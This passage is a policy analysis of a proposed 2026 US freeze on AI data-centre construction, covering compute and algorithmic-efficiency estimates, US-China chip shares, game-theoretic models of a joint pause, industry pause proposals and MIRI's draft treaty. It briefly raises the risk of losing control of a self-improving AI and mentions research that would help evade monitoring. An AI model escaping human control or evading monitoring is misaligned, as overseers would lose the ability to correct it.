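Many sceptics expect researchers to make up for missing hardware by finding more efficient methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it falls about 3.5-fold. At the threefold rate, a task that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Within nine years, a single eight-chip machine would be enough.

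Even if efficiency kept improving threefold a year throughout a freeze, it would not fully replace new chips. The compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. Together, the two gains have the same effect as 15 times more compute each year. Without larger training runs, only the efficiency gain would remain, and companies would need almost two and a half years to make an advance that now takes one. The sceptics are right that a freeze would not stop progress, but by this calculation it would slow progress a lot once developers had run out of chips to reassign.

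It is less clear whether researchers could keep finding improvements at the same rate. Barnett's evidence suggests that limits on compute would do little to stop researchers from finding new methods, even though he works at MIRI, which wants a halt to frontier development. He examined 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and calculated how much compute the original researchers used. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100 chips. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used a single machine with eight older chips.

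The hardware used for new innovations has roughly doubled each year, and Barnett expects a typical innovation to need about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if the trend continues. A construction freeze would leave developers with far more than that, since OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A freeze would therefore rarely make a single experiment of this kind impossible, but it would limit how many experiments a company could run at once and how large the biggest could be.

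Those limits could still matter, because Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the papers that introduced each innovation. He left out failed attempts, most later tests at larger scale, methods that companies keep secret, and methods they apply after the main stage of training. These omissions are probably large, since final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

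*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives a stronger reason to think that progress in methods depends on compute. Earlier research had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than ten times more efficient.

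Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods help much more at large scale. A transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, to reach modest performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extending these results to the scale of real models, they could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain. They attributed 88 per cent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better way of dividing compute between larger models and more training data. Both changes helped more as companies spent more on compute, so some of what looked like steady invention may have come from buying more chips.

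The largest model tested had only 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so applying the results to frontier models requires a large extrapolation. A freeze would also leave companies at today's very large scale, where they would keep the benefits of existing methods and lose only the further gains from growing.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also found that only some improvements depend on scale. Methods that work at any scale gave their small models up to 3.5 times more performance for the compute used, while methods suited to large models made the small ones worse. They also compare DeepSeek-V3, trained in about 2.8 million chip-hours, with Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed about 31 million hours on better chips for similar or worse results. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but if they are roughly right, a developer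 with restricted access to chips found a way to train with far less compute. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware may slow progress but can't prevent it.

These studies suggest that progress in methods would probably continue during a freeze but probably not fully offset it. How much that progress would slow is very uncertain. Barnett suggests that a shortage of chips would lead researchers to end weak experiments sooner and favour methods that need less compute. Such methods would reduce the delay, but they could later help people with few chips build dangerous systems.

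Some sceptics think current language models will never reach human-level ability, and worry that a freeze might push companies to search for a better approach sooner. But experiments on any new approach would probably also need many chips, so a freeze would likely slow that search too.

### Why a one-year freeze may gain only months

When Sanders announced his bill in March 2026, critics argued that even a year without construction might delay frontier capabilities by only months. They said companies would instead spend their money on research with the chips they already had, or on power supplies for later construction.

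It is compatible with the nine-year estimate, which assumes that compute never starts growing again. A rough calculation for a one-year worldwide freeze can use the same assumptions. If larger training runs account for half of progress, falling a year behind on training compute delays progress by about six months. Researchers lose little during the freeze, but afterwards they have fewer chips than they would have had without it. Since compute accounts for 70 per cent of the growth in research effort, they eventually lose about 70 per cent of a year's progress in methods, or about four months of overall progress.

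The total delay is about ten months if construction resumes at its old pace and companies don't move chips into training. Moving chips could reduce the delay to a few months. A one-year freeze by one country would cause an even shorter delay, unless it persuaded other countries to join.

### Would ending the freeze cause a sudden jump?

How much overhang a pause creates depends on whether it stops training or construction.

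Suppose a government banned large training runs for two years but let companies keep building data centres. If their compute tripled each year, they would have nine times as much when the ban ended. A developer could then immediately start a training run nine times as large as any before the ban, skipping the intermediate models that might have shown researchers what to expect.

During a construction freeze, researchers keep improving their methods while the number of chips stays the same, and companies can use each improvement in their next training run. Capability therefore keeps rising, though more slowly, and developers and regulators can study each new model. When the freeze ends, companies have few unused chips in working data centres.

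Some potential for later progress would still build up. Gundlach and colleagues' results make it plausible that researchers would discover methods that work well only at a larger scale than anyone could reach during the freeze. Companies could also save money, buy land and build power plants. Chipmakers could keep producing chips and store them until there was somewhere to install them.

These reserves would take time to turn into running data centres. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about six months and building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years. The largest sites and their power plants take roughly two to three years. Half-finished buildings would be ready sooner, because a site can usually start operating about 150 days after its roof is complete. The first extra capacity might therefore arrive within six months of the freeze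 ending, and most of the rest over the next one to three years. Officials could slow this further by issuing permits in stages.

The effect of a freeze also depends on whether companies would then return to their old growth rate or catch up with where they would have been. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes these as two simplified models of what follows a pause in larger training runs, and says the truth is probably somewhere between them. The delay would be permanent if companies only resumed their old rate, but would end soon after the freeze if they caught up.

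Catching up after a construction freeze would require a great deal of stored hardware. Take the earlier example of a country that has 250 units of compute when a one-year freeze begins. Without the freeze, it would have had about 1,560 units after two years. To reach that total one year after the freeze ends, it must install about 1,310 units in that year, compared with 375 if it merely resumed its old growth rate. It could do so only if chipmakers had kept producing chips during the freeze as they would have without it, and builders had somewhere to put them all.

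Anyone who stockpiled chips during a freeze would have to pay for them while they sat in storage and newer designs overtook them. Chipmakers would be more likely to cut production or sell elsewhere, although the export ban in the Sanders bill would close most foreign markets to American hardware. Companies might make up much of the lost time after a short freeze that left many sites half-built. They would probably stay behind for years after a longer one, because suppliers would also have put off building new chip factories, which take four to five years to complete.

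## The argument that restraint cedes ground to rivals

When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill, several opponents called it a gift to China. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had warned that a moratorium on data centres would mean waving a "surrender flag". Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, wrote that he refused "to help hand the lead in AI to China", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*. In Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested renaming the bill the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act". Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the moratorium "idiocy". In September, after the heads of the leading AI companies had warned about the pace of development, President Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to FOX 9's *AI leaders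 warn safety measures aren't keeping pace with rapid development*.

Remarks this short leave most of the argument unstated. To show that the United States should not freeze construction alone, it needs five premises:

1. Leadership in AI brings a decisive military or economic advantage.
2. American leadership depends on building data centres in the United States.
3. China will not slow down if the United States does.
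4. A freeze would last long enough for the United States to lose its lead.
5. Losing the lead would be worse than building without protections.

The argument does not apply to a joint freeze that China also observes, which would need an agreement and a way to verify compliance. It also does not rule out every safeguard. In the same remarks, Trump said that "we could put guardrails" on AI.

### What winning would mean

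The AI race may have no finish line. If AI is a general-purpose tool like electricity, a country six months behind has somewhat worse tools for six months. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a bank's report for its clients, treats the competition as a broad test of each country's government and economy, and no longer just a race for the best model. Much then depends on how widely businesses and armed forces use AI. A freeze could do real harm by leaving American companies with the best models but too few chips to serve everyone who wanted them. Those companies have a large commercial lead to protect. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

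A small lead could be decisive if AI systems took over AI research. The first country to reach that point might pull further ahead every month, and the second might never catch up. This is the strongest case for the first premise. But such recursive self-improvement is also the development that worries safety researchers most, so anyone who relies on it to show that the race matters also has to take seriously the danger of losing control of the winning system.

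### American and Chinese shares of compute

In the newest estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to find that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted large computing clusters and found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's capacity and China 15 per cent, or five to one. The two estimates count different things, so the change does not prove that the US lead has grown. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's cluster data, warns that the Chinese figures include only verified systems and are therefore lower bounds.

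China's share also depends on whether one counts smuggled and rented chips as well as those Chinese companies officially own. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies officially owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 per cent of the world total, though the number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese companies could use about another million in data centres abroad, or 5 per cent of the world total.

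Together these come to about 13 per cent. ChinaTalk's own total is similar, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million) out of about 20 million worldwide. A colleague who worked backwards from the needs of China's AI models arrived at nearly the same figure. If rented chips count as Chinese, the American lead is nearer five to one.

These figures measure peak arithmetic speed, which understates China's ability to run finished models. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, made for the Chinese market. By this measure they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for running finished models because of its fast memory.

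The American lead over China has probably widened during 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents this year and Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, about 880,000. If the United States gets its usual 72 per cent of Nvidia's chips, it will end the year with about 31 million H100-equivalents, while China will have roughly 3 million within its borders. A freeze that began in January 2027 would then start from a lead of very roughly ten to one. Google's and Amazon's own chips would raise that ratio, but a freeze would leave some of the newest American chips with no data centre to run in.

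### How long a frozen lead would last

If American compute stops growing and China's continues to grow at a steady rate, the time until China catches up is:

years to parity = ln(American lead) ÷ ln(China's annual growth factor)

If the United States starts with five times China's compute and stays at that level while China's doubles each year, the American lead falls to 2.5 times after one year and 1.25 times after two. China catches up about four months later.

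| American lead at the start | China grows 1.3× a year | 1.5× | 2× | 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 6.1 years | 4.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 7 to 1 | 7.4 years | 4.8 years | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 to 1 | 8.8 years | 5.7 years | 3.3 years | 2.5 years |

How long China takes to catch up depends more on its growth rate than on the size of the lead. Increasing the lead from five times China's compute to ten times adds only a year if China doubles its compute annually, but slowing China's growth from 2.5 times a year to 1.3 times more than triples the time it needs to catch up.

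The table assumes a complete and permanent freeze in the United States. If operators could keep replacing old chips with better ones, American compute might still grow by about 40% a year. If China's compute doubled every year, a seven-to-one American lead would then last about five and a half years instead of 2.8.

A one-year freeze would not let China catch up in any of these cases. If China doubled its compute during the year, a ten-to-one lead would fall to five to one, and would stay there if both countries then grew at the same rate. The fourth premise is therefore a weak argument against a one-year freeze, as long as the government ends it on time. It is weaker still against the state pauses, which Rystad expects to reduce American capacity by at most a few per cent. It is much stronger against the federal bill, which has no expiry date.

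### Chips, electricity and money in China

Chinese companies would struggle to double their compute each year without foreign chips. They began 2026 with about 2 million H100-equivalents inside China. Huawei's output for the year would raise that by a little over 40%, and smaller Chinese chipmakers would add some further capacity.

A memory shortage may limit Huawei's output in 2027. Its chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign memory this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Nvidia's output grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, 1 per cent would be about 600,000 H100-equivalents in 2027 and 1.4 million in 2028. China's stock would then grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year, as in the slowest column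 of the table. Even with very generous assumptions about Huawei's chip production, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) expected its output to fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027.

American export policy can change these figures quickly. From December 2025 to May 2026, the Trump administration approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Most of that compute would come from chips about as fast as an H100, so the approvals covered roughly as much compute as Huawei will produce all year. If all of the chips arrived, China's stock of compute would nearly double in 2026.

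Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, where the government wants companies to use Chinese processors. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

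A day earlier, the US government had issued a rule barring Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. Until then, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy these chips without a licence and rent them out. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. If the government enforces it, the rule could remove up to a third of the compute that ChinaTalk counted as available to Chinese companies.

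China has more room to expand its electricity supply than its chip supply. In 2024 it added more than 400 GW of generating capacity, though most of that was solar and wind, which generate power only part of the time. Plentiful power helps make up for inefficient chips. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia gets the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips from 170 MW. Epoch AI puts that at 7 per cent of the computing power at Colossus 2. Horinger uses roughly two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same computing power.

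31 million H100-equivalents would need about 65 GW at Horinger's efficiency. China could probably supply that over several years, and developers might find power easier to get there than in the United States. But more electricity cannot help China catch up sooner if it lacks the chips to use it.

Money is another limit. Horinger has cost about $6.4 billion so far, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, closing the gap to 31 million would cost about $2.2 trillion. Costs will fall as chips improve, but Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest only a little over $53 billion in three years, according to Kyle Chan's April 2026 testimony to a House committee. The Chinese government could spend far more if it made catching up a national priority.

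China looks unlikely to catch up with the United States within two or three years if American export controls stay in place. That looks quite possible, however, if the United States freezes construction and sells China the chips that American sites can no longer install. Forecasts beyond 2030 are much less certain, because Huawei plans to start stacking layers of circuitry in its AI chips that year and China may eventually build its own advanced chipmaking machines.

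### Why the models are closer than the chips

At the current pace of chip sales, a seven-to-one lead in compute equals about two years of growth. The lead in models is much shorter. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, trail the best closed models by about four months. Chan put the lag of China's best models at "several months or more". Developers can tune models to do well on popular tests, so the real gap may be larger than test scores indicate, but it is unlikely to be as large as the gap in chips.

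One reason is that a follower can copy the leader's models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one, which takes far less experimentation than finding out how to produce such answers. A follower could also steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and would then need only enough chips to run the model, not enough to train it. More American data centres would not prevent either kind of copying, but better security at AI companies might.

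Good methods can also make up for a shortage of chips. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, achieves comparable results on several tests because its developers chose and cleaned its training data carefully. China has the researchers to find such methods. TIME cites a Stanford analysis that found more than half of the team behind DeepSeek's R1 model had never left China to study or work.

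These facts weaken the second premise, since the American lead in models depends on more than buildings. They also show a weakness in the parity calculation, because the United States could lose that lead long before China had as many chips. If a freeze halved the pace of American progress while Chinese developers continued at full speed, a four-month lead would disappear in eight months and a one-year lead in two years.

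That example is too pessimistic about the first few years. American developers could move chips from other uses into training, and the Chinese companies would need ever more chips to keep up their pace. Some of the Chinese companies' progress also comes from copying American models. If the Americans slowed down, they would have less to copy, and it is harder to overtake a leader than to follow one closely.

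The distribution of chips matters too. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone used nearly as much compute as there was in all of China, where many developers shared it. Epoch AI noted that training at the largest scale was difficult with Huawei's chips because they were often defective and spread across many developers. A single Chinese company would need a large part of the national supply to match one American rival. The Chinese government could order companies to pool their chips, but those companies would have to give up other work.

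American frontier developers could also take over chips from other users, but only temporarily. Epoch AI expects the top developers to take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, after which their growth will depend more directly on how fast companies build data centres. A freeze in 2027 would therefore threaten the American lead more slowly than one in 2029.

### Building in the Gulf instead

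American companies could also respond to a freeze by building abroad. In 2025 Epoch AI listed plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and run with American partners, and a 3 GW site in South Korea. It also listed about 2 GW in Saudi Arabia and 1 GW in India. More recently, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counted almost 24 GW of very large projects outside the United States and Europe, but warned that they may be more likely to fall through.

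Even if developers completed all these projects, they could not quickly replace the capacity the federal bill would stop, since 56.7 GW is under construction in the United States. The Gulf has also become a riskier place to invest. Epoch AI wrote in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz caused by the war in Iran could disrupt investment between the Gulf and the AI industry.

Moving AI development abroad would weaken both the freeze and the argument that it cedes ground to rivals. If OpenAI trained its next model in Abu Dhabi, the freeze would have done little to delay dangerous AI, and an American company would still hold the lead. But the United States would have lost some control. American inspectors would need the host's permission to enter the site, local rulers could demand a share of the compute, and a nearby war could destroy the building. Chinese customers might also find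 it easier to rent capacity there than in Texas. They already rent in Southeast Asia, where ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses a large data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor.

### Whether an export ban would hold

The Sanders bill's ban on exporting AI hardware is meant to stop this leakage. In the short term foreign buyers would have few alternatives, and a country cut off from Nvidia in 2027 could not buy the same amount of computing elsewhere. Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia and cannot meet demand at home. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, but mainly to American designs.

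A ban could eventually create competitors that do not exist today. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, argued that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese chipmakers. A ban covering nearly the whole world would give South Korea, Japan and Europe a reason to fund their own chip designs too. They could use TSMC's factories and South Korean memory, though new designs and factories would take years.

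Smuggling would also increase. The existing controls target only a few countries, yet hundreds of thousands of chips have reached China. In the largest case so far, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a company that sent much of it on to China. Epoch AI guesses that journalists and authorities detect only about a quarter of diverted chips. With construction frozen at home and exports banned, American companies might have large stocks of unused chips, and buyers almost everywhere would want them.

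The ban could even speed China up if it angered allies. CFR attributes the weakness of Huawei's manufacturing partner to American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. The only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines is Dutch. If Washington refused to sell AI chips to the Netherlands, the Dutch would have less reason to keep withholding those machines from China. An export ban limited to China and to data centres that serve Chinese companies would avoid this problem but leave American companies free to build in the Gulf.

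### Racing could endanger the winner

Critics of the rivalry argument reply that a race is dangerous even for the winner. A congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The physicist Max Tegmark responded that "an AGI race is a suicide race", as Common Dreams reports. If nobody can control the winning system, it matters little which country built it. Competition also makes control less likely, because a developer with a four-month lead may lose it by spending six months testing its model.

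Defenders of the buildout can argue that the United States should extend its lead now so that American companies can slow down when the dangerous systems arrive. A developer four months ahead would lose its lead if it paused for six months of testing, but one that is two years ahead would not. On this view, a construction freeze would use up the lead too early.

This is a good answer in principle, but it assumes that American companies would use their lead to work on safety. They are racing one another as well as China. OpenAI might be two years ahead of every Chinese developer and still only weeks ahead of Anthropic. More chips for both would not change that, so the plan also needs a law or agreement that makes American companies slow down together. OpenAI's training pauses show that a company will sometimes stop on its own after an accident, but they are weak evidence that it would stop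 for a year with a rival close behind.

### The risk of sabotage

A state that seems about to win the AI race may also provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would sabotage any state's open bid for a monopoly on superintelligence. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

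A state that expects a rival to gain permanent dominance has little to lose by acting first, and the more decisive the advantage assumed in the first premise, the stronger its reason to attack. It could begin with spying and secret cyberattacks on training runs, then move on to attacks on power stations and the data centres themselves. A large campus is an easy target because its location is public and its cooling and power equipment is outdoors. As Common Dreams sums up the argument, such a race would destabilise the world instead of making the winner secure.

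Supporters of expansion have several answers to the warning that rivals might attack data centres to stop a developer from reaching superintelligence. Rival governments may not know when a developer is close, since satellites can't detect progress in methods. Sabotage might delay a developer by only a few months if it has copies of its model elsewhere. China would also risk war with a nuclear power over a forecast that could be wrong, and it has not attacked American data centres during the current buildout. A government that feared attack could spread its sites out and protect them better without building fewer.

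Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still wanted the United States to stay competitive, partly by making more AI chips at home, and to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. They did not conclude that it should stop building. Their argument counts against an open bid for dominance, such as the Manhattan Project for AI that the commission proposed, more than against an ordinary commercial data centre. But the Chinese government may find it hard to tell the two apart when the American president says that whoever wins AI wins.

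The threat of sabotage also weakens the fifth premise. If that threat can stop an American bid for dominance, it can stop a Chinese one too, so the United States might lose the lead without China gaining a monopoly. The United States would still need to be close enough behind to know what China was doing and to interfere.

### Would China react to an American freeze?

The third premise treats China's plans as fixed, but some supporters of restraint think those plans depend on what the United States does. They argue that if Chinese leaders are building because they fear American dominance, an American freeze would reduce that fear and might strengthen officials in Beijing who want more caution. A freeze would also show that a government can stop a profitable industry for the sake of safety. Opponents expect that Chinese leaders would instead see a rare chance to get ahead and order companies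 to build faster.

The evidence so far fits neither view very well. China's pace seems to depend mostly on chips, money and its wish for self-reliance. Its government has held up American chips in Hong Kong even though they would help its companies catch up, which would be odd if it were determined to win quickly at any cost. It has also kept expanding its own chip industry, for reasons that would remain if construction stopped in Texas. Huawei opened two more buildings at Horinger between May and August 2026 and is working on others.

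If chip supply sets China's pace, an American freeze would at first neither slow China down nor speed it up much. The third premise would then be roughly true, but the fourth would be less alarming, because a country already building as fast as it can get chips cannot suddenly build much faster. Over five or ten years, Chinese leaders could respond by putting more money into chipmaking, but nobody can say with confidence whether they would.

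### Which loss would be worse

The fifth premise compares two harms, an AI catastrophe and lasting Chinese dominance, which people weigh very differently. Suppose a unilateral freeze made an American AI catastrophe two percentage points less likely but a Chinese one a point more likely, because Chinese developers would be more likely to reach dangerous systems first. The total risk of catastrophe would fall by one point. If the freeze also made lasting Chinese dominance ten points more likely, the freeze would be worthwhile only to someone who thought a catastrophe more than ten times as bad as Chinese dominance.

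Many people would say that human extinction is far more than ten times as bad as living in a world led by China. Someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction and expects the catastrophe to be more like a very large cyberattack could reasonably disagree. The result also depends heavily on the ten-point figure, which seems too high for a one-year freeze that starts from a ten-to-one lead and could be too low for an indefinite freeze without controls on chip exports.

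The premise also assumes that the only alternative to losing the lead is building without protections. Safety standards for training or release might also reduce the lead, but they would leave the chips in place. An opponent of the freeze who accepts the first four premises still has to explain why the United States could not build and regulate at the same time.

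## Whether rivals could agree to wait together

If the United States and China stopped building at the same time, neither would overtake the other, and the rivalry argument would lose most of its force. Whether they could do so depends on what each expects the other to do and on how dangerous each thinks frontier AI is.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a simple case, the United States and China each choose whether to build or wait. If one country takes the lead, it gains 10 points and the other loses 10. Building also risks a catastrophe, in which each country would lose 100 points whichever of them caused it.

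Suppose officials put the chance of catastrophe at 4 per cent if one country builds and 6 per cent if both do. A country that builds alone expects 10 points from its lead minus 4 for the risk, or 6, while the country that waits expects −14. If both build, neither leads and each expects −6. The American score comes first in each cell.

| | China waits | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| US waits | 0, 0 | −14, 6 |
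| US builds | 6, −14 | −6, −6 |

If China waits, the United States does better by building (6 instead of 0). If China builds, the United States still does better by building (−6 instead of −14). China faces the same choice, so both build and end up with −6, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both waited. In this prisoner's dilemma, each country could rely little on the other's promise to wait, because each would want to break its own promise even if it were certain that the other would keep theirs.

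Now suppose officials put the chance of catastrophe at 14 per cent if one country builds and 20 per cent if both do.

| | China waits | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| US waits | 0, 0 | −24, −4 |
| US builds | −4, −24 | −20, −20 |

If China waits, the United States now does best by waiting too, because a lead is no longer worth the danger of getting it. If China builds, the United States still prefers to build, because waiting would leave it behind and still facing most of the danger. This is an assurance game, in which each country wants to wait if it trusts the other to wait. With these numbers, a country does better by waiting if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to wait, because waiting gains 4 points if the other waits and loses 4 if it builds.

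The first game turns into the second when the expected harm from one country building alone exceeds the value of a lead. In this example the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, because a catastrophe is ten times as bad as falling behind. The threshold would be 0.1 per cent for someone who thinks human extinction is a thousand times as bad as falling behind, and much higher for someone who expects a milder catastrophe. Both governments have to believe the risk is above their threshold, because if China still saw a prisoner's dilemma it would build, and the United States, expecting this, would build too.

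The danger the second country adds by building also matters. If the chance of catastrophe rose from 14 per cent when one country built to 28 per cent when both did, each would do better to wait whatever the other did, and neither would need an agreement.

AI companies face a similar choice among themselves, and people who follow them closely disagree about whether it is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes both sides. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, says the companies feel locked into a prisoner's dilemma with one another and, to a lesser extent, with China. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, denies that it is one. He thinks the danger is now so great that a company should stop even if the others carry on, and that stopping would make it easier for the others to follow.

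The tables treat the choice as a single decision, but rivals can change their choice from month to month. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two countries can keep an agreement going if each can detect cheating early and respond by building again. A country that cheats then gains only the progress it makes before its rival notices. Satellite images would reveal a new data centre long before it was running, so a country that broke a joint construction freeze would gain little before the other responded. A secret training run on existing chips could give a country an advantage much sooner.

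### Who has offered to wait

Several industry leaders have said they would slow down if others did. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also speaking at Davos, said an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach. But if the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work it out.

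On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. Its report, *When AI Builds Itself*, said the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". A pause would require well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July. Its signatories at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. As Mowshowitz points out, they want governments to be able to slow AI later but are not asking for a pause now. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's.

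Amodei went further in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Second, companies would coordinate with each other on the pace of progress. Third, governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

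As reported, these proposals all concern how fast companies develop models, not how much they build. A company could support all of them while doubling its number of data centres. But more chips would make a pause on training harder to keep, because a company that broke it could get further ahead before its rivals responded.

A company that promises to wait if others do gives up nothing as long as the others keep going. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai make this criticism of Anthropic in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They point out that the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before calling for a pause and released two new models five days after. They also say Anthropic expressed only a vague willingness to join a pause itself.

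The new models do not show whether the offer was sincere, since in an assurance game even a company that honestly wants to wait still builds until the others agree to stop. Letting evaluators into the company is better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic accepted that burden before its rivals had agreed to anything.

Companies have also backed away from promises to stop alone. In a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Bernie Sanders quoted OpenAI's 2025 statement that it would "halt further development" if a model reached a "critical" level of capability before strong safeguards were in place. In August OpenAI said its Astra model might have reached that level. OpenAI locked the model down and took extra precautions, but according to thezvi it had no interest in an extended pause.

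Hammond wants American companies to solve the problem among themselves before anyone negotiates with China. He suggests using a section of the Defense Production Act that lets competitors cooperate without breaking antitrust law. The companies would form a consortium to share safety practices, pay for an independent body to verify them, and enforce coordinated delays. This would turn the companies' promises into obligations, but Hammond admits it leaves the question of China open.

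### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for a pause between countries comes from MIRI, a nonprofit that wants frontier AI development halted. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before a developer elsewhere reached the frontier.

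The agreement sets two limits on training, measured in total calculations (FLOP). It bans runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a hundredth of what a recent frontier model takes. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> require approval and monitoring, and smaller ones require neither. The ban would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they would let the parties change it.

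Existing data centres could stay open and keep running today's models, but the agreement prohibits any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the banned level but only about two weeks to reach the level that requires approval, so small developers could break the approval rule without inspectors seeing it.

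The coalition would have to find the chips before it could monitor them. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and intelligence gathering. Sales records would miss smuggled chips, and analysts have only a rough idea of how many smuggled chips China has.

A limit on calculations would also weaken over time. If training methods keep tripling in efficiency each year, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations could match one of today's frontier runs in a little over four years, or somewhat later if the gains are smaller at that scale. The agreement therefore also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or help people evade monitoring. This may be the hardest part to enforce, since a researcher can work out a better method on a whiteboard.

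Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement the world would give up useful AI, possibly for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets and that authoritarian governments might abuse the system, though the researchers think the present course carries more of that risk. They accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and suggest building up to one in stages.

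### The Compute Pause Button

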